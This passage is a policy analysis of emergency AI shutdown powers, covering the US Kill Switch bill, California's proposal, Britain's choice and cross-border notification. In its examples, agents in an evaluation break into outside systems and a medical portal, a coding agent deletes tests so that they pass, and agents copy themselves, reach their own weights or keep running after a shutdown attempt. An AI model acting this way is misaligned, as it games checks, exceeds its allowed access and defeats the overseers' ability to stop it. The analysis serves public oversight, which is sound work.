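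- conduct by the system that its developer or operator didn't intend, and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The thresholds for deaths and damage are much lower than California's 50 casualties and $1 billion in property damage. "Economic damage" is also broader than "property damage". A faulty agent that stopped an airline's bookings for two days could cause $100 million in losses without damaging any property.

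The Secretary can act on sabotage, concealment or loss of control even if nobody has been hurt. The bill's examples of lost control include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains unauthorised access to its own weights, but the general definition has no minimum severity. If a coding agent is told to make a program pass its tests and deletes the tests instead, it has arguably pursued an unintended goal, and the company would have to report this within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Developers often see this kind of cheating, so the Secretary could receive thousands of trivial reports and would have legal grounds for an order after any of them.

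### An incident must already have happened

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower. The Secretary may order a shutdown only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred", so a dangerous ability alone is not enough.

The Secretary could not have used this bill against Claude Fable 5, though Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to the June 2026 order against Anthropic, in which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". The evidence against the model was a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found. On the public facts, the model hadn't sabotaged a shutdown, hidden anything, pursued a goal of its own or killed anybody.

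The definition also leaves out the theft of weights by a human, though it covers a model that gets hold of its own weights without permission. In the theft imagined earlier, the Secretary could have acted only if the thief's attacks killed 10 people, cost $100 million or met one of the other definitions.

The bill does mention risk in its rules on what companies must be able to do. When writing those rules, the Secretary must consider a graduated set of measures for use when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident:

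1. slow the system down, or limit its users or computing power;
2. disable one of its abilities;
3. suspend it;
4. shut it down;
5. move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Requiring a company to be able to slow a model down is different from ordering it to do so. Even with good evidence that an agent was about to escape, the Secretary could not yet use the bill's emergency power, which requires an incident. Congress could fix this by allowing a short, limited order on evidence of credible risk, while still requiring an incident before a full shutdown.

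### Seven days without an answer

After an incident, the Secretary may order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the event. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance, for example through an inspection, and report to Congress. The fine for defying an order is up to $20 million a day. That would ruin a company earning $500 million a year, but one earning $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to pay for a while. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order.

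Suppose the Secretary orders a shutdown at noon on Monday, March 1, 2027. The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If it waits until then, the Secretary has until the following Monday to reply, and silence counts as a refusal. The company has until April 30 to challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. The model stays off throughout, unless the court intervenes.

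These deadlines are an improvement on the June order, which had none. But the official who orders a shutdown also hears the first appeal and can reject it by doing nothing. The bill sets no standard of proof and no expiry date, and it doesn't require the Secretary to publish reasons. It also gives the Secretary no deadline for deciding whether to act, so a Secretary could ignore a report of an escaping agent without breaking any rule.

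### Would it have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the bill would cover the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it. The agents that carried out the attack were taking part in the ExploitGym test, and the bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults.

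OpenAI could argue that the bill wouldn't apply to the attack. The attack happened during an evaluation, and the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". Most of the agents also ran on a model that OpenAI hadn't released, and Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others. But the bill defines a covered system by its training cost, not its release, so an unreleased model may count if the company sells another one.

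The Secretary would have a good argument that the testing exclusion stopped applying on July 11, when the agents entered another company's systems. The bill defines red-teaming as a test "in a controlled environment" that "simulates real-world conditions". OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's live servers, and they were not a simulation. By OpenAI's own account, summarised in Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), the models exceeded the intended scope of the evaluation. Also, some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

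The Secretary's reading fits the bill's purpose better, and a court might well accept it, but the wording is ambiguous. A clearer exclusion would cover only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. Developers could then provoke dangerous behaviour safely without having to report every result.

Even if the bill had covered the attack, it would have done little to stop it:

| OpenAI's knowledge | Report due under a 15-day rule | What had happened by then |
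|---|---|---|
| June 27: staff see agents probing the research network | July 12 | The agents had entered Hugging Face a day earlier |
| July 5: responders find that someone has taken over shared software | July 20 | OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack |
| July 20: OpenAI recognises its role | August 4 | OpenAI had announced it two weeks earlier |

The June and July 5 warnings also concerned agents inside OpenAI's systems during a test, so the exclusion would probably have applied to them. A shutdown order on July 11 was impossible in practice because nobody yet knew whose agents were involved.

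The bill would have helped more with the breach of the Australian Medicare portal, since the agent there was doing research rather than taking a test. OpenAI discovered the breach on August 11 and would have had to report it by August 26, 15 days before it told Australia. But the report would have gone to the Department of Homeland Security, and the bill doesn't require anyone to warn the victim.

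### The bill's prospects

On November 26, 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu's office had published a text dated July 13, ten days before he introduced the bill, and the article's description matches that text on the thresholds, the 15-day report, the fines and the testing exclusion. Lieu wanted the House to pass the bill before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027; otherwise, someone will have to reintroduce it.

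The next Congress will be friendlier to binding rules on AI. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post in the House. But President Trump opposes such rules. Overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so supporters would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that kill switches might win veto-proof majorities, though he calls this less clear than the support for other measures.

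### California's proposal

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required the largest developers to build a kill switch. In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, he asked state agencies how to require one, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He released the agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. According to Random Lengths News, four outside experts advised on it, including Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office.

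California officials could order a developer to halt a model on "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order once the imminent danger passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate what happened and update its safety guidance.

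Unlike the federal bill, this would let officials act before an incident. Whether they could act early enough depends on how courts read "compelling evidence". There can be compelling evidence of a serious risk even when a catastrophe is unlikely. A log showing that an agent has twice tried to copy itself to an outside computer might qualify, even if the agent had only an 8% chance of succeeding that day. If a judge required compelling evidence that the catastrophe would happen, officials would usually have to wait until a shutdown could do much less good. The legislature could prevent this by setting separate tests for the probability of catastrophe and the quality of the evidence.

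CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state's shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to act, so the developer would have the first chance to contain the danger. This makes sense because the developer's engineers know the system and can usually stop it faster than an official can draft an order. But companies rarely refuse outright. In June 2026 Anthropic and the White House disagreed over whether Anthropic had refused or had only asked for more time. In July OpenAI tried to shut down the research models behind the Hugging Face attack, but nine days after blocking the test it found another version still running. A law based on this proposal would need a deadline for containment and somebody outside the company to check the result.

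The report also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, and widening the range of incidents that companies must report. The wider range matters more. In the imagined theft of April 2027, the 48-hour deadline alone would have required the company to report by May 5 instead of May 18, still a month after it discovered the loss. If the law also covered stolen weights, the company would have had to report by April 7.

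Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. A demonstration is more useful than a written assurance because a company may learn from it that nobody has a complete list of where the model is running.

California's recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts, and it reconvenes on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Congress might interfere. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would stop states from adding incident-reporting duties, although one of its two sponsors is rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress, not the states, must control a technology so central to national security and foreign relations. An order from California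 could shut down a model that hospitals in Ohio and ministries in Japan depend on, and voters in those places could not hold California's officials responsible. On the other hand, many of the engineers who would carry out the order work in California.

### Britain's choice

In September 2026, the British government rejected a last-resort power to shut down AI systems. In an emergency, ministers would therefore have to rely on general laws such as the Civil Contingencies Act.

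An AI system that was disrupting hospitals or the power supply could meet the Act's definition of an emergency, and ministers could try to include a shutdown order in the temporary regulations the Act allows. Parliament's early vote and the 30-day limit are stronger checks than any in either American proposal.

The Act's weakness is that it doesn't require a developer to build a way to stop its model, keep useful logs or tell ministers that an agent has escaped. Officials would have to draft the order, decide whom to send it to and find out whether it was technically possible, all during the emergency. They would also find it hard to enforce the order against a company whose engineers and computers were in the United States. A power written in advance could settle the technical questions, but it would still be hard to enforce abroad.

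### The case for restraint

The Cato Institute wants an independent finding of danger before officials use emergency powers over AI, followed by legislative approval and an expiry date. Londono (2026) adds in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a shutdown should require a clear threshold and a judge's permission. An earlier article, *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026), warned that the government's power to punish AI companies already has few clear limits and could threaten protected speech. An official shouldn't be able to take a chatbot that criticises the President offline by calling its answers an unintended goal.

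Requiring a judge's approval before a shutdown would prevent some abuses, but waiting for it would reduce the benefit of shutting down. In the earlier example, an immediate shutdown on an 8% alarm averts an expected $80 million in losses, and each day of delay halves that benefit. Waiting an hour for a judge costs about $2 million of it, 12 hours about $23 million, and a full day $40 million. Having a judge on call at night would therefore preserve most of the benefit, but an ordinary hearing a week later would be too late to be useful.

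American surveillance law offers a compromise. In an emergency the Attorney General may authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent immediately, but must apply to a special court within seven days. An AI law could similarly let an official order a pause of 24 or 48 hours and require a judge's approval for anything longer. Approval by a legislature takes longer, so it suits an extension of several weeks better than the initial order.

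Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, doubts the power would work. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to deal immediately with a cyber intrusion, and thinks officials are more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to meet the government's minimum standard and then stop competing on safety. The Hugging Face case supports his doubts about speed, because the agents did much of their damage in 13 hours and OpenAI took nine days to recognise them. His worry about a minimum standard is weaker, because companies can still exceed it and, as Lieu points out, no law now requires them to have a shutdown mechanism.

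Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), object to the emphasis on extraordinary intervention. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and would rather make society better able to absorb failures and recover from them. They think many of the best defences lie outside the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but email filters and bank checks can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the email. They also warn that trying to limit powerful AI to a few companies makes society more fragile, because a failure at one of them then affects everyone.

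Resilience works even if nobody declares an emergency, and it protects against models that no government can reach. But it takes years to build, and replacing old software in hospitals won't stop an agent that is already attacking one. The two approaches also complement each other. In the earlier example, a shutdown that caused $180 million of harm to hospitals and other users was worthwhile only if the chance of a real event exceeded 20%. If those users had backups that cut the harm to $20 million, the threshold would fall to 4%, and officials could act on much weaker evidence.

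### What supporters reply

Supporters of a shutdown power argue that the government will act in an emergency anyway. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's complaint about the June order, which was that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for using it. A law that specified who could declare an emergency and provided for appeals would at least give a company rules it could hold officials to.

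This is the best argument for a bill of this kind, but it only partly applies to the present one, which leaves export law as it is. A government that couldn't prove a covered incident, or that disliked the 48-hour appeal, could have the Commerce Department send another private letter. Michigan's governor got round a limit on her powers in a similar way in 2020. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to order an emergency shutdown, or apply the same safeguards to the other ways.

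Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, a campaigning group, says that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He thinks customers will trust agents more if developers can stop them. Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. That is evidence of support for companies having a switch, which even many critics accept, but much weaker evidence about which official should be able to order its use.

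Some of the people whom such a law would regulate also want one. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined possible legislation on November 30 that would let the government block models that fail independent safety tests. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Both proposals concern whether to allow a model into use, and there is usually time to gather evidence for that decision. They would reduce the number of emergencies but wouldn't establish what to do during one.

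Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers haven't made clear who can order a shutdown, what it would cover or when it is justified. The federal bill names an official but is much vaguer about what to shut off, since "such technology" could mean one faulty agent, one version of a model or every product built on it. In June the government restricted two models because of a jailbreak reported in one of them.

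### Who could act across borders?

No international body can order a developer to shut down a model. The European Commission comes closest, but it can restrict a model only in the EU. Chatham House has proposed crisis mandates, which would decide in advance who may act in a crisis. Governments would find it easier to agree on a mandate to share evidence or convene governments than on one to shut down another country's most valuable software.

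A treaty requires governments to warn other countries about nuclear accidents. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on April 26, 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident only on the evening of April 28, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Under it, a government must "forthwith" notify the countries that could be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, if an accident releases or is likely to release radioactive material that may cross a border and matter to another country's safety. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then any information that would help others limit the harm.

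The convention has several features worth copying. The duty to report begins before anyone is hurt, the notice goes to possible victims, and each country must name a contact for urgent messages. The convention gives no foreign government control over the reactor, which is probably why so many governments could accept it. It also lets governments choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, and an AI treaty would probably need a similar exception for military systems.

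Sweden could detect Chernobyl's fallout without Soviet help, but AI incidents leave no equivalent signal for other countries to detect. When OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare portal, the victim noticed nothing for 12 weeks. A treaty would have obliged the US government to tell Australia only what it knew, and no law had required OpenAI to tell the US government. International notification therefore depends on national laws that require AI companies to report break-ins and near misses.

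In September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi, the United States announced a channel between the two countries for AI incidents. If an American company's runaway agent entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a prompt call over the channel could explain that it wasn't. But the caller needs reliable information from the developer, and the other side has to believe it. The channel also gives neither government the authority to stop a model in the other's territory. Each would still need someone authorized to declare an emergency and the power to order a shutdown.

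### Copies that no order can reach

All of these powers work through a company that controls the model. If a thief has copied the weights, the stolen copy will keep running even if the developer fully obeys a shutdown order. The Kill Switch Act wouldn't help officials much in shutting down the computers running the stolen copy, because a cloud company that unknowingly rents machines to the thief isn't necessarily a covered entity.

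The same is true if a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. The developer can switch off its own service but not the copies on other people's machines. The federal bill would require covered companies to be able to "shut down such technology". If that means every copy, the requirement could amount to a ban on publishing the largest models, but it could also be read to cover only the copies that the company runs itself. The Secretary must consider how companies release weights when revising the definitions, so Congress would be leaving the choice between these readings to the official who also gives the orders.

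| Rule or proposal | Declarer | Evidence | Power | Review | Effect on copied or published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Homeland Security secretary, after consulting two other officials | A covered incident has occurred; no stated standard of proof | Order a company to restrict or shut down its system | Petition within 48 hours, answer within five days, court petition within 60 days | None on copies outside the company's control |
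| California's report (not law) | State officials, if the developer doesn't contain the danger | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of lost control | Immediate halt, using the least restrictive measure | A court can suspend the order; it ends when the imminent danger passes | None on copies outside the company's control |
| Cato's conditions (proposal) | An official, with a judge's permission | A clear-cut threshold and an independent finding | Temporary shutdown | Judge beforehand, then the legislature; fixed expiry | None on copies outside the company's control |
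| UK Civil Contingencies Act (in force) | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | An emergency, necessity and urgency | Temporary regulations, which might include a shutdown | Parliament within seven days; courts; 30-day limit | Could reach computers in Britain, if officials find them |
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | No completed evaluation expressly required before a restriction | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | EU Court of Justice | Can stop further supply in the EU, but can't erase copies |
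| 1986 nuclear convention (a model for AI) | Government of the country where the accident happens | An actual or likely release that may affect another country | None; the government must notify others | Negotiation, then arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless a state has opted out | A similar AI treaty could warn other countries to look for copies |
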